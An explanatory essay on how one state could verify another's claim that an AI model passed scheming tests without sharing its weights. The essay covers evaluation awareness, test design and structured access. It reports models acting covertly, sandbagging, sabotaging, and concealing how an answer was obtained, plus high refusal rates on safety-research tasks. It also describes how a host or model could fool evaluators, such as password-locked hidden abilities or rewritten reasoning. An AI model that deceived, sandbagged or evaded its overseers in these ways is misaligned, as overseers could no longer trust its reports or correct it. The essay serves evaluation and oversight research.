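# Verifying AI deception tests between states without sharing model weights

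## The claim one state would have to prove to another

Developers of advanced AI models, and some governments, test those models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the developer or user did not intend. A scheming test, also called a deception evaluation, gives the model chances to deceive people or act without their knowledge, and records whether it takes them. If a state claimed that its models pass such tests, other states could check by rerunning the tests on a copy of each model, but few governments would hand over a copy. How much could the other states establish without one?

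In a hypothetical case, state A runs a model, M, as an agent in the control rooms of its electricity grid, which also supplies part of neighbouring state B. B's government fears that M might one day work against its operators. A answers that M has passed scheming test T, a set of 400 simulated shifts. In each shift, M could switch off a monitoring program or leave something out of its report to the engineers, with a fair chance of going undetected, but A says it never did either. B may send questions, experts and perhaps equipment, but it may not have M's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

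A is the host state, whose model is under test and which makes the claim. B is the inspecting state, which wants to check it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls these roles the Prover and the Verifier, and points out that some agreements would put each state in both at once. If a private company built M and ran T, A's government could be passing on a claim that it has not checked itself.

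### Why A keeps the weights

Training sets a model's weights. The weights and a much smaller description of how to combine them make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it. Developers save the weights as files, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Training produces a series of checkpoints and later adjustments add more, so two checkpoints with the same product name can behave quite differently.

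*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want a model's weights above any other file. They are the product of all the data, computing power and research that went into the model. By the estimates it cites, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The figures are old, but the gap between them still shows how much a thief would save. A thief avoids the training cost, pays only to run the model, and can use it without restrictions or monitoring.

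Nobody can recall a copy, either. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the same point about weights that developers publish on purpose: from then on they have lost control. So A cannot lend M to B for a week of testing. (Publication would also remove most of B's problem. B could download M, test it at leisure, and ask A only whether this is really the model in the control rooms.)

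B would learn more from the file than what M can do. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind a model. These are very valuable. By the paper's figures, improved algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

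Governments share the companies' worry about stolen models and also see theft as a threat to national security. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that stolen American models could strengthen China's military as well as its economy. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to stop treating the security of the leading laboratories as a private business decision. Guarding the weights may not be enough to prevent copying. According to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, three American security agencies say that China-based companies practise distillation on American models, which means collecting a model's outputs and training another model on them. B could use the questions and answers from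 a long series of tests in the same way, so A has a reason to limit even B's conversations with M.

### Why B hides its questions

B also needs to keep the 400 shifts secret, because if A's engineers know them in advance, they can train M to behave well only in those 400. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building verification devices into AI hardware, gives this as a reason for hiding test content from developers. Harack and colleagues advise states to build the testing infrastructure in the open, so that anyone can look for faults, but to keep some tests secret from every other state.

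At least one government already takes this approach in a related field. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order US President Donald Trump signed in June, gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls the joint requirement mutual privacy and argues that the evaluator's privacy has received particularly little attention. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that, without special tools, either the company has to risk sending out its model or the evaluator has to risk sending in its questions.

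A can object to secret questions in good faith. Harack and colleagues imagine a test that includes pictures of military equipment in a particular camouflage pattern. The inspecting state learns about a possible weakness in the host's forces from whether the model recognises the pattern. A will therefore want to see B's questions before they run, and B will refuse, because A could then train M on them. The two could ask a third party to vet the questions, but that party would also need vetting.

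### Five links

A's short sentence, "M passed T", contains five separate claims, and B has to believe all of them:

1. The test was sound, so that a scheming model would probably have failed it.
2. The model that took the test was M.
3. The test ran honestly, in the way A describes.
4. A reported the result in full.
5. The model that took the test is the one A now uses.

Earlier work divides the claim into fewer than five parts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) requires the right model, secrecy on both sides and a test that measures what it should. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) divides any such claim in two: some configuration of the system showed the property, and the system people use today is that configuration. Five parts are useful here because a host could cheat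 on any one of them and be honest about the rest.

Whether the test was sound depends first on what the two states mean by scheming. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines it as covert misalignment, and its examples include coding agents that bypassed safeguards against deleting files in order to finish a task. *SchemeArena* (2026) defines it more narrowly, requiring that the agent pursue a long-term goal of protecting itself or gaining power and deliberately hide this. An agent that covertly removes a safeguard only to finish its work would apparently not qualify. If T uses the narrow definition and B means the broad one, M can legitimately pass the test and still do what B fears.

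A must also prove that the tested model is M, since it could substitute a tamer checkpoint of M or a smaller model. The usual remedy is a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that identifies a file without revealing it. A computes the fingerprint from the weights and gives it to B before the test. If A later swaps the file, the fingerprints no longer match. But a match shows only that A hasn't changed the file, so B still needs a reason to think that the file is M. Harack and colleagues see a related danger in storing committed information that nobody ever opens, even in part, because a lie in it could go unnoticed for a long time.

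Even with the right weights, A could run the wrong test. A model that works as an agent runs inside a scaffold, which is the software, instructions and tools around it. A could add a line to the instructions telling M that examiners are watching. It could also remove the tools M would need to misbehave, edit the transcripts afterwards, or use a lenient program to grade them.

A state can mislead another without forging anything, by leaving out unfavourable results. Companies have done this on a public leaderboard, with much less at stake. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, let a few favoured companies test several variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. In a simulation, trying ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, and extra entries could help even when the models were identical. Repeating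 a scheming test has a similar effect. Suppose M does scheme but gets through a full run of T undetected one time in five, and the runs are independent. After ten runs, A has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of holding at least one clean result that is entirely genuine.

The last link can break without any bad intent. Ristea and Mavroudis note that a model's behaviour depends not only on its weights but also on its instructions, tools, filters, settings, and the software and hardware that run it. Providers change these on their own schedules, often without changing the model's name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model shortly before the update could not know whether their findings still applied. A might likewise revise M's instructions the morning after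 the test for ordinary reasons.

Two of the links also require A to prove a negative. A must show that it ran no tests beyond those it reported, and that no model other than the tested one is at work in the control rooms. Harack and colleagues stress that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but needs a great deal of evidence to prove it lacks one. A can partly address this by accounting for a finite resource such as computing power, since the more of it A can explain, the less remains for undeclared activity. This probably works better against secret training runs than against secret test runs. Four hundred simulated shifts need very little computing compared with training a large model, and could fall within the margin of error.

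B needs all five links to hold, so its doubts add up. If B is 90 per cent sure of each link, and the doubts are independent, it should be only 59 per cent sure of the whole claim. Running several checks on the same link reduces B's doubt about it. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of evading one check and a 5 per cent chance of evading another, so it has a 1 per cent chance of evading both if the checks are independent. B would usually gain more from adding a second check to its weakest link than from perfecting one it already trusts.

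### Allies, wary partners and rivals

How much B has to check depends on what it thinks A would do to deceive it.

If A and B are allies, B mostly worries about mistakes, such as a careless test or a mislabelled checkpoint. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that outside evaluations of AI rested almost entirely on trust that developers were not working against the evaluators. That trust may be enough between allies. Even allies may not share models freely, though. In October 2026, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* listed unknowns about the Trump administration's unpublished AI framework, including whether it rules out sharing models with other foreign governments.

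Wary partners trade and sign agreements with each other, but each expects the other to shade the truth when doing so is easy and carries little risk. A host state in this kind of relationship would probably not tamper with chips, but it might well report only the best of ten runs or be slow to mention an update. B's checks therefore have to make small lies risky but don't have to address elaborate ones.

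A rival state can use all its resources to cheat. It owns the building, employs the technicians, can call on its intelligence services, and may have had the hardware to itself for months before an inspector arrives. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent of this kind, and suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China could check on each other. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough for this, including chips with secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated environments meant to hide data even from the machine's owner. If B is a rival, it is also the state most likely to steal M given the chance. So as trust falls, B needs more access and A will grant less. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and note that a method that showed compliance and revealed nothing else could eliminate it.

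### Authenticity and validity

A test result is authentic if the test happened as described: M took T, nobody interfered, A reported everything, and M is the model in use. The result is valid if it means what it seems to mean, which here is that M does not scheme. Of the five links, only the soundness of the test concerns validity.

Cryptography can help show that a test result is authentic, but it cannot make 400 simulated shifts a good guide to a real one. A commitment can fix which file A tested, and a signature can show that nobody has altered the test record since. Encryption can also protect a sound test by keeping B's questions from A's engineers.

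Harack and colleagues describe a trick that no check of authenticity would catch. A state trains a model to conceal its dangerous abilities unless the prompt contains a password only that state knows. Inspectors would find nothing, even with the right model, a properly run test and a complete report. Further training meant to bring the abilities out might also fail, since there may be no trace of them to amplify. The example concerns hidden abilities, but a host could presumably try to hide scheming in the same way. M might also hide scheming without A's help, if it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves well until the test is over.

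Scher and Thiergart see securing an evaluation as mostly a set of narrow technical problems, which they expect to be solved sooner than the long-term scientific work of making it measure the right thing. If engineers secure the evaluation first, B could receive an authenticated result from a test whose meaning is still in dispute.

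## What passing a scheming test shows

Even if state B accepts that state A's result is authentic, B still has to decide what it can conclude about model M from 400 clean shifts. That depends on how the testers built test T and whether M could tell it was being tested.

### How testers build a scheming test

A scheming test usually puts the model in a short simulated job. The model has a goal but meets an obstacle, and one way around it is to hide something from people. In T, M's goal might be to keep the night's costs down. Halfway through the shift, it finds that a truthful report would lead the engineers to override its plan. It could leave out the awkward detail, and nothing in the simulation suggests that anyone would check.

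*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes several real tests of this kind from Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for scheming. In one, the model keeps a log of measurements, some over a required limit, and can falsify entries to avoid penalties. In another, it fills in a private survey that will decide what powers it gets in a later deployment. It then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. The model has deceived the board if it changes its answers in the copy.

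The log test gives the model a goal and pushes it hard to pursue that goal. The survey test does not, so any motive for lying has to come from the model. How hard a test pushes greatly affects its results. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the deception rate on the log test was 3.4 per cent when the instructions stated the goal plainly, and 21 per cent when they added that nothing else mattered. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, describes a similar pattern in Muse Spark, where Apollo found limited scheming in realistic settings and much more when the model had strong incentives and favourable conditions.

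B learns little from the result "M passed T" until it knows how much pressure T put on M. Almost any model might pass a test with no pressure. But extreme pressure can make a test less realistic. Meta points out this problem in one well-known benchmark, whose scenarios leave the model no ethical way to keep its goal.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Apollo designs its tests so that a model's action alone shows whether it failed, but a model can write a false log entry by mistake. In a study with OpenAI, Apollo therefore had people read the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts) in every run flagged by the automatic check. They counted only the runs in which the model had plainly written that it would lie or hide something to reach its goal. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on the study, Hobbhahn (2025) recalls that this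 took six people several full days. A looser standard would have roughly doubled the reported rates.

Reading the flagged runs removes false alarms but cannot find failures that the grader missed, and a record is clean only if there are none. Apollo checked for missed failures in its training scenarios by running one agent told to cheat whenever possible and another told never to cheat. B could ask A to do the same with T. If the grader passes the agent that was told to cheat, B should give M's pass no weight.

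### Capability and propensity

T measures propensity, which is what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. A capability test measures what the model can do when it tries. To test M's capability, the testers would count how often it succeeded when told to disable the monitoring program unnoticed.

A model that could not hide anything even on request would reassure B more than one that could but did not. Meta relies partly on this kind of evidence for Muse Spark, which struggled to pursue a hidden objective without doing noticeably worse at its main task. The argument is becoming weaker for the strongest models. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a running list of the organisation's findings, records that in February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex achieved near-perfect scores on tests of sabotage in AI research and beat the human baselines. B cannot count on a model like that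 being unable to deceive, so most of the reassurance has to come from propensity tests.

Low capability scores can also mislead, because a model may underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In September 2025, Apollo found evidence of sandbagging in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic.

### Training a model to pass

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo and OpenAI in September 2025, showed how much training can improve a model's results on scheming tests and why better results are hard to interpret. OpenAI summarised the study in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information. They used these as a proxy for scheming because, as Hobbhahn explained, models at the time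 did not pursue coherent goals across contexts.

Researchers trained two OpenAI models already in public use, o3 and o4-mini. They first wrote a short set of rules, beginning with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception. They gave a model the rules and collected runs in which it behaved well and used the rules in its reasoning. Then they removed the rules from those runs and trained the model on them, so that it would learn to follow the rules without seeing them. In a last round, they rewarded honest actions and ignored the reasoning, since rewarding the reasoning could teach a model to write whatever scores well.

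The training scenarios were simple and narrow. For the test, other researchers independently built 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, covering sabotage, sandbagging, misreporting and other behaviour. Covert actions by o3 fell from 13 per cent of runs to 0.4 per cent, and those by o4-mini from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent. On conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI measured deception in these conversations differently and warns against comparing the two sets of results directly, but also says it does not fully understand why the drop was not larger.

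From this training, a model could have learned not to deceive people, or it could have learned to notice when it is in a deception test and be honest there. Either lesson would produce the same clean record in all 26 evaluations.

There was some evidence that o3 behaved better after training partly because it recognised tests more often. After training, it wrote that it was being tested for honesty or alignment in about 5 per cent of runs, roughly twice as often as before. To find out whether this reasoning affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the passages where the model had recognised a test and let it continue from there. The rate of covert actions rose from about 13 to 24 per cent. When they inserted test-aware reasoning where there had been none, the rate fell from about 24 to 18 per cent.

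This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model's reasoning and its behaviour changed too. But the model still acted covertly in nearly a fifth of runs when they planted the thought that it was being tested. Hobbhahn thinks it very likely that awareness explains some but not all of the thirtyfold fall.

In the same study, the researchers also trained o4-mini to sabotage another model covertly, and then gave it the anti-scheming training. Afterwards it sabotaged much less often, and a larger share of the remaining sabotage was open. But when the researchers searched for hard cases, they still found some in which it sabotaged covertly. T is a fixed set of shifts, so it would not include such a search for M's weak points unless B sent people to do one.

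M can become good at spotting tests without any dishonesty by A. OpenAI and Apollo also studied an internal model during ordinary training to make it more capable, before any safety training. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, the share of alignment tests in which its output expressed awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although that training included no alignment tests. Hobbhahn suspects that being able to identify what a task is really checking helps a model in almost any kind of training. A's own engineers could therefore be surprised by M's awareness.

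### A government institute tests four models

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests companies' models, sometimes before release. Its position is a little like B's, with a friendly and cooperative host. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports its tests of GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

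In every scenario the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company, on a project to monitor or change the behaviour of an AI model. It could sabotage the project by quietly doing the work badly. The testers varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the assistant worked alone or with a user, and whether it was helping to change itself or another model. A second AI model played the user and made up the replies from the assistant's tools. If a conversation stopped making progress, for instance because the assistant refused, the second model could go back to an earlier point and try another approach.

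The institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a small share of runs, but people reviewed some of these and judged all of those to be false alarms. In most of them, the model had made an imperfect choice and given reasonable grounds for it. Souly and colleagues say the grader was hard to tune because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on. So nobody knows how much real sabotage it would have missed.

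Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also refused many of the tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document describing the model and its tests, includes later figures from the institute. Sonnet 4.5 refused in 62 per cent of interactions on safety research, Opus 4.5 in 60 per cent and Opus 4.6 in 26 per cent. An open refusal is not scheming, but it gives no evidence about what the model would have done if it had accepted the task, so the number of useful runs can be well below the number the tester reports.

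The institute measured evaluation awareness in two ways. One was to count how often a model raised the possibility of a test without prompting:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

These counts are generous because they include passing mentions by models that went on to treat the scenario as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not read its chain of thought, so its count of zero is little evidence that it didn't suspect one.

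The institute also showed models pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one from its own staff's real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked which came from a test. On ordinary coding tasks the best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models did much better on the sabotage scenarios, and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes. They could still recognise a test from the subject of the task, even though the simulated surroundings were convincing.

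Souly and colleagues offer a partial defence. A model that suspects a test whenever the stakes are high should also suspect one when it meets a similar task in real use, and should behave the same way there. This works only if the test has the same mix of situations as real use, and T's mix would probably be different. If most of its 400 shifts are emergencies and most real nights are quiet, B gets evidence about how M behaves in emergencies but very little about quiet nights, when M could just as easily leave something out of a report.

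The institute calls its results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage safety research. It warns that a model might sabotage research only when very confident that nobody would catch it, or only after a trigger missing from the tests. The tests also covered a limited set of scenarios and no other route to harm.

### When a model knows it is being tested

In January 2026 Apollo received two early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, two days apart. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's outputs referred to being in a test so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment and stated, in a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. A host state with the same record could truthfully announce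 that outside experts had found nothing seriously wrong, and omit the experts' reservations about their tests.

Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo had seen. In its reasoning, the model often called scenarios "alignment tests", named Apollo among the likely testers, and wrote that it should act well because this was a safety evaluation. Meta compared runs in which Muse Spark had voiced suspicion of being tested with runs in which it had not, and found a statistically significant difference in behaviour in 3 of 20 alignment evaluations. One of these checks whether a model reports that an image is missing. Muse Spark invented an answer in 14 per cent of the runs where it had voiced suspicion and 32 per cent of the others. Meta treats this comparison as a first step because something else could have caused both the suspicion and the better behaviour.

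Meta's figures are another reason for B to keep its questions secret. Muse Spark's outputs expressed suspicion in an average of 17.6 per cent of runs on publicly available tests, compared with 1.0 per cent on Meta's internal tests, which had not been publicly discussed. The training data may have included discussion of the public tests, or the internal tests may have been more realistic. Secrecy would help B in the first case and better simulation in the second, and B can use both.

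A model that voices less awareness of being tested may still recognise tests just as often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026) reports that its Sol model voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16 per cent of Apollo's samples, compared with 43 per cent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, but cautioned that the lower figure could mean either that Sol recognised fewer tests or that its recognition had become harder to see.

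METR (2026), another testing organisation, goes further. It says it might become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models may have learned to hide them. METR thinks that a conventional test before release cannot settle whether they have, and that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems. A good result may still be genuine, but B has to consider what else could have produced it.

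All these rates are based on what models write down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that six openly available models distinguished tests from ordinary conversations internally but rarely mentioned this in their output. Models can also solve some problems without writing out any reasoning. According to OpenAI's system card, the UK institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol, working without visible reasoning, could handle maths problems that take people about 3.6 minutes, compared with 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The institute noted that this was still below the estimated trend for the best public models.

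### What a thousand clean runs would prove

Suppose the testers extend T to 1,000 different shifts, M works through each one once, and the grader finds no failures. M's true failure rate could still be above zero. If M fails each shift with probability p, and the shifts are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent, and smaller for any higher p. So B can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.)

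Now suppose M recognises 60 per cent of the shifts as tests and always behaves well when it does. Those 600 runs would have been clean however M behaves at other times, so B learns nothing from them. That leaves 400 informative runs, and the bound rises to 3/400, or about 0.75 per cent.

A control room with three shifts a day has 1,095 a year. A failure rate of 0.3 per cent would mean about three covert acts a year, and 0.75 per cent about eight. To bring the bound below one covert act a year, B would need about 3,300 informative runs. If M still recognised 60 per cent of test shifts as tests, the full test would need more than 8,000 shifts.

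Discarding all 600 recognised runs may be too pessimistic. In the Apollo and OpenAI study, inserting test-aware reasoning reduced covert actions by about a quarter, from 24 to 18 per cent. If M reacted to recognising a test in the same way, each recognised run would still provide three quarters as much evidence as an unrecognised one. The 600 would count as 450, and the bound would be 3/850, or about 0.35 per cent. The bound therefore depends heavily on how strongly awareness affects M, and a figure from a 2025 model is a poor guide to that.

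Other unknowns raise the bound. If the grader catches only 80 per cent of failures, the bound rises from 0.75 to about 0.9 per cent. If M recognises some tests without stating this in its output, fewer than 400 of the runs are informative, and B cannot tell which.

The 400 are also not a random sample of the situations M will meet. The bound holds only for situations like them, and they are probably the least dramatic shifts in T, since dramatic ones are easier to recognise. The bound might hold well for routine reporting but not at all for a night when M learns that A plans to replace it. More runs would not reveal misbehaviour that occurs only in response to something T never contains.

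### What B can still learn

A failure is easier to interpret than a pass. If M switches off the monitoring program during a shift that it believes is a test, B has good reason to worry about what M will do in real shifts. Models still fail tests that they recognise. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that misaligned actions stayed common in many alignment tests even as the model reasoned increasingly about grading and oversight. GPT-5.6 Sol often guessed wrong about what Apollo was measuring. In one assessment of sandbagging, it was completely mistaken about the purpose in roughly 70 per cent of samples. A model that misunderstands what a test measures cannot reliably pass it, so T could catch a scheming M even if M knew that it was being tested.

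Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise. The UK institute's simulated coding work was nearly indistinguishable from real coding work. OpenAI found very little reasoning about tests or grading when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations of real ChatGPT and coding traffic. T could similarly start from records of real shifts in A's control rooms and change as little as possible. But ordinary records contain few of the high-stakes moments that worry B most, and Hobbhahn expects any gain in realism to be lost as models improve.

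Comparing models avoids some of these problems. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a later round of testing, in which the institute again found no spontaneous sabotage, this time in 297 scenarios. The institute then added a test that starts the model partway through a task, after another model has begun a sabotage attempt. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7.

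All four models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked, so differences in this ability probably do not explain the ranking. It is less clear what the ranking predicts. The institute considers these results less direct evidence than its tests of spontaneous sabotage, because a model may never inherit a half-finished sabotage attempt in real work.

B could ask A to run T on M's predecessors. If an earlier model covertly failed 5 per cent of the shifts and M fails none, B learns that T can detect scheming in at least one related model, which it could not learn from a clean pass by M alone. B also learns that something changed between the two models. If M mentions tests about as often as its predecessor did, the change is more likely to be better behaviour than better recognition of tests, though M could still be recognising tests more often without saying so.

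B would have to insist on the same conditions for both models. The UK institute could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full chain of thought but not those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and it advises caution about comparisons that depend on the reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026) instead compares runs of the same model. It changes features such as the strength of oversight or a threat to the model, and measures how each affects the model's mentions of being tested. That analysis had to leave out every model whose reasoning the researchers could not consistently read. B would face the same limit unless A let it read M's reasoning. B could also compare M with earlier checkpoints only if A had kept them.

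## What an examiner can learn through controlled access

A can keep M on its own machines and let B's examiners work with it through a controlled interface. This is called structured access, and its value depends on what the interface lets B see and do. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe a range of access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. Black-box access, at one end, lets an examiner send prompts and receive answers. What they call de facto white-box access, near the other end, lets an examiner run any process on the model without copying it. Each step towards white-box access gives B better evidence about deception but also gives A more to lose, and A runs the machines at every step.

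### Answers and reasoning

With access only to M's answers, B can run test T itself and grade the transcripts, so it no longer has to trust A's grading or A's choice of which results to report. B can also follow up on anything odd that M does. But B can't see whether M noticed the test.

A's main risk at this level is distillation. Some interfaces also return the probability the model gave to each possible next word. With these probabilities, B could reach a precise result in fewer runs, but attackers can also use them to work out undisclosed details of a model's design, such as the width of its internal layers, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. They suggest that legal agreements could contain this risk. Such agreements may be enough for two companies under one legal system, but rival states have no court that both would obey.

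A can easily cheat because it knows which questions come from B. It could send them to a better-behaved model, and nobody outside would see the switch. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how they ran. An AI developer wouldn't need a detector, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

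A can also keep B's questions. Some companies promise certain customers that they will store nothing, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, don't give commercial models their fully private questions and test them on a separate "semi-private" set. B should probably assume that it can use each secret question only once.

B would learn more from M's raw chain of thought. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the chain of thought helps show whether a deceptive act was deliberate and is currently the main evidence that a model has recognised a test. The UK institute could read it for only some of the models it tested, which weakened its comparisons.

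Permission to edit the reasoning would be even more useful. The experiment on o3 depended on such edits, which an interface that only displays the reasoning would not allow.

Reasoning is also more useful for distillation than answers, because it shows the steps. A could cheat by passing M's reasoning through a second model that rewrites the awkward parts, leaving no gaps for B to see.

### Altered versions of the model

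Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. They may also keep a version without that training, which testers call "helpful-only". Apollo Research argues that such versions can reveal tendencies towards deception or power-seeking that safety training has suppressed but not removed. They should also refuse fewer tasks, so B would waste fewer runs.

A would be giving a foreign government's staff a model that helps with almost anything, including cyberattacks. B could also learn how M's safeguards work by comparing the two versions. Bucknall and colleagues note that this kind of knowledge makes safeguards easier to get around.

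The results would also be hard to interpret. B has no independent way of knowing how M should behave without its safeguards, so A could train a well-behaved "unprotected" version just for the test. If the unprotected version misbehaved, A could fairly reply that it is not the model used in the control rooms.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. B could choose examples meant to bring out behaviour that A had trained M to hide, though this might fail, as it might with a password-locked ability. B could also train M and one of its predecessors on the same few tasks that reward leaving something out, and compare how quickly each learns to do this.

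B could fine-tune M to drop its refusals or to work on B's own projects, even without seeing the weights. A would therefore want to limit the training and delete the altered copy afterwards. A would also see B's training examples and could guess from them what B suspects.

A could cheat by skipping the training or by training a different model. To detect skipped training, B can add a harmless invented fact to its examples, such as the name of a substation that does not exist, and ask the model about it later. A correct answer shows that A trained a model on B's examples, but not that the model was M.

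### What the activations show

A model processes text by turning each piece into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computing its output from them. Researchers can examine these activations for information that does not appear in the output.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case close to B's problem. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which held the answer to its task. While fixing something else, it ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It then submitted that answer without disclosing how it got it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. The cover-up was visible in its written reasoning. Anthropic also examined the model's activations, and found no worrying patterns when the model wrote the search, but strong patterns associated with cheating once the search returned the answer. This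 suggests that the search was probably an accident, although the concealment was deliberate. If M left something out of a shift report, B would likewise want to know whether the omission was accidental or deliberate.

Anthropic also used activations to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in transcripts from automated audits, which put the model through staged scenarios. It first removed the scenarios that openly mentioned tests or monitoring. It then took the activations at one point just before each of the model's turns and used a tool to turn them into sentences. A grader checked those sentences for signs that the model had identified the scenario as a test, and a separate check covered what the model wrote.

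There was no sign of awareness in 83.0 per cent of turns, and the evidence was ambiguous in 9.4 per cent. The other 7.6 per cent showed awareness. In 6.5 per cent of all turns it appeared only in the activations, in 0.8 per cent only in the text, and in 0.3 per cent in both.

These percentages count individual turns. When Anthropic counted whole conversations, about 29 per cent showed unspoken awareness in at least one turn. As a control, it examined about 2,700 turns from its internal use of Claude Code and found unspoken awareness in only seven, so the tool seems to raise few false alarms on ordinary work. Anthropic cautions that real high-stakes work might produce more.

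The tool also missed about three-quarters of the turns in which the model's text showed awareness, which made up about 1.1 per cent of all turns. It read the activations at only one point per turn, so it may have missed awareness that arose later, while the model was writing. B would want evidence from both the text and the activations.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how the tool works. Researchers make three copies of a model. They leave the first unchanged to supply activations, train the second to describe an activation in words, and train the third to rebuild the activation from those words alone. They judge a description by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

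In this later work, the descriptions showed awareness at a higher rate, 16 per cent, in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The model never mentioned a test in its text. The rate was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1 per cent in real conversations that users had agreed to share. The 16 per cent does not show that awareness had risen since the audits of Mythos Preview, because it concerns another model, Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a transcript if any of 50 sampled points showed a sign of awareness. In its system card for Mythos 5, a newer model, Anthropic again reports significant awareness that the model does not always put into words.

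It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. Mythos Preview showed it especially often in some audit scenarios, including those that threatened the model with shutdown, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in those scenarios and in the others.

The descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic found that they sometimes invent details of the text the model was reading, so it looks for recurring themes and other evidence before relying on them. In Anthropic's test on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, auditors found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the tool, compared with less than 3 per cent without it. Even with the tool, they missed the motive at least 85 per cent of the time, so B would learn fairly little if it used the tool on M and found nothing.

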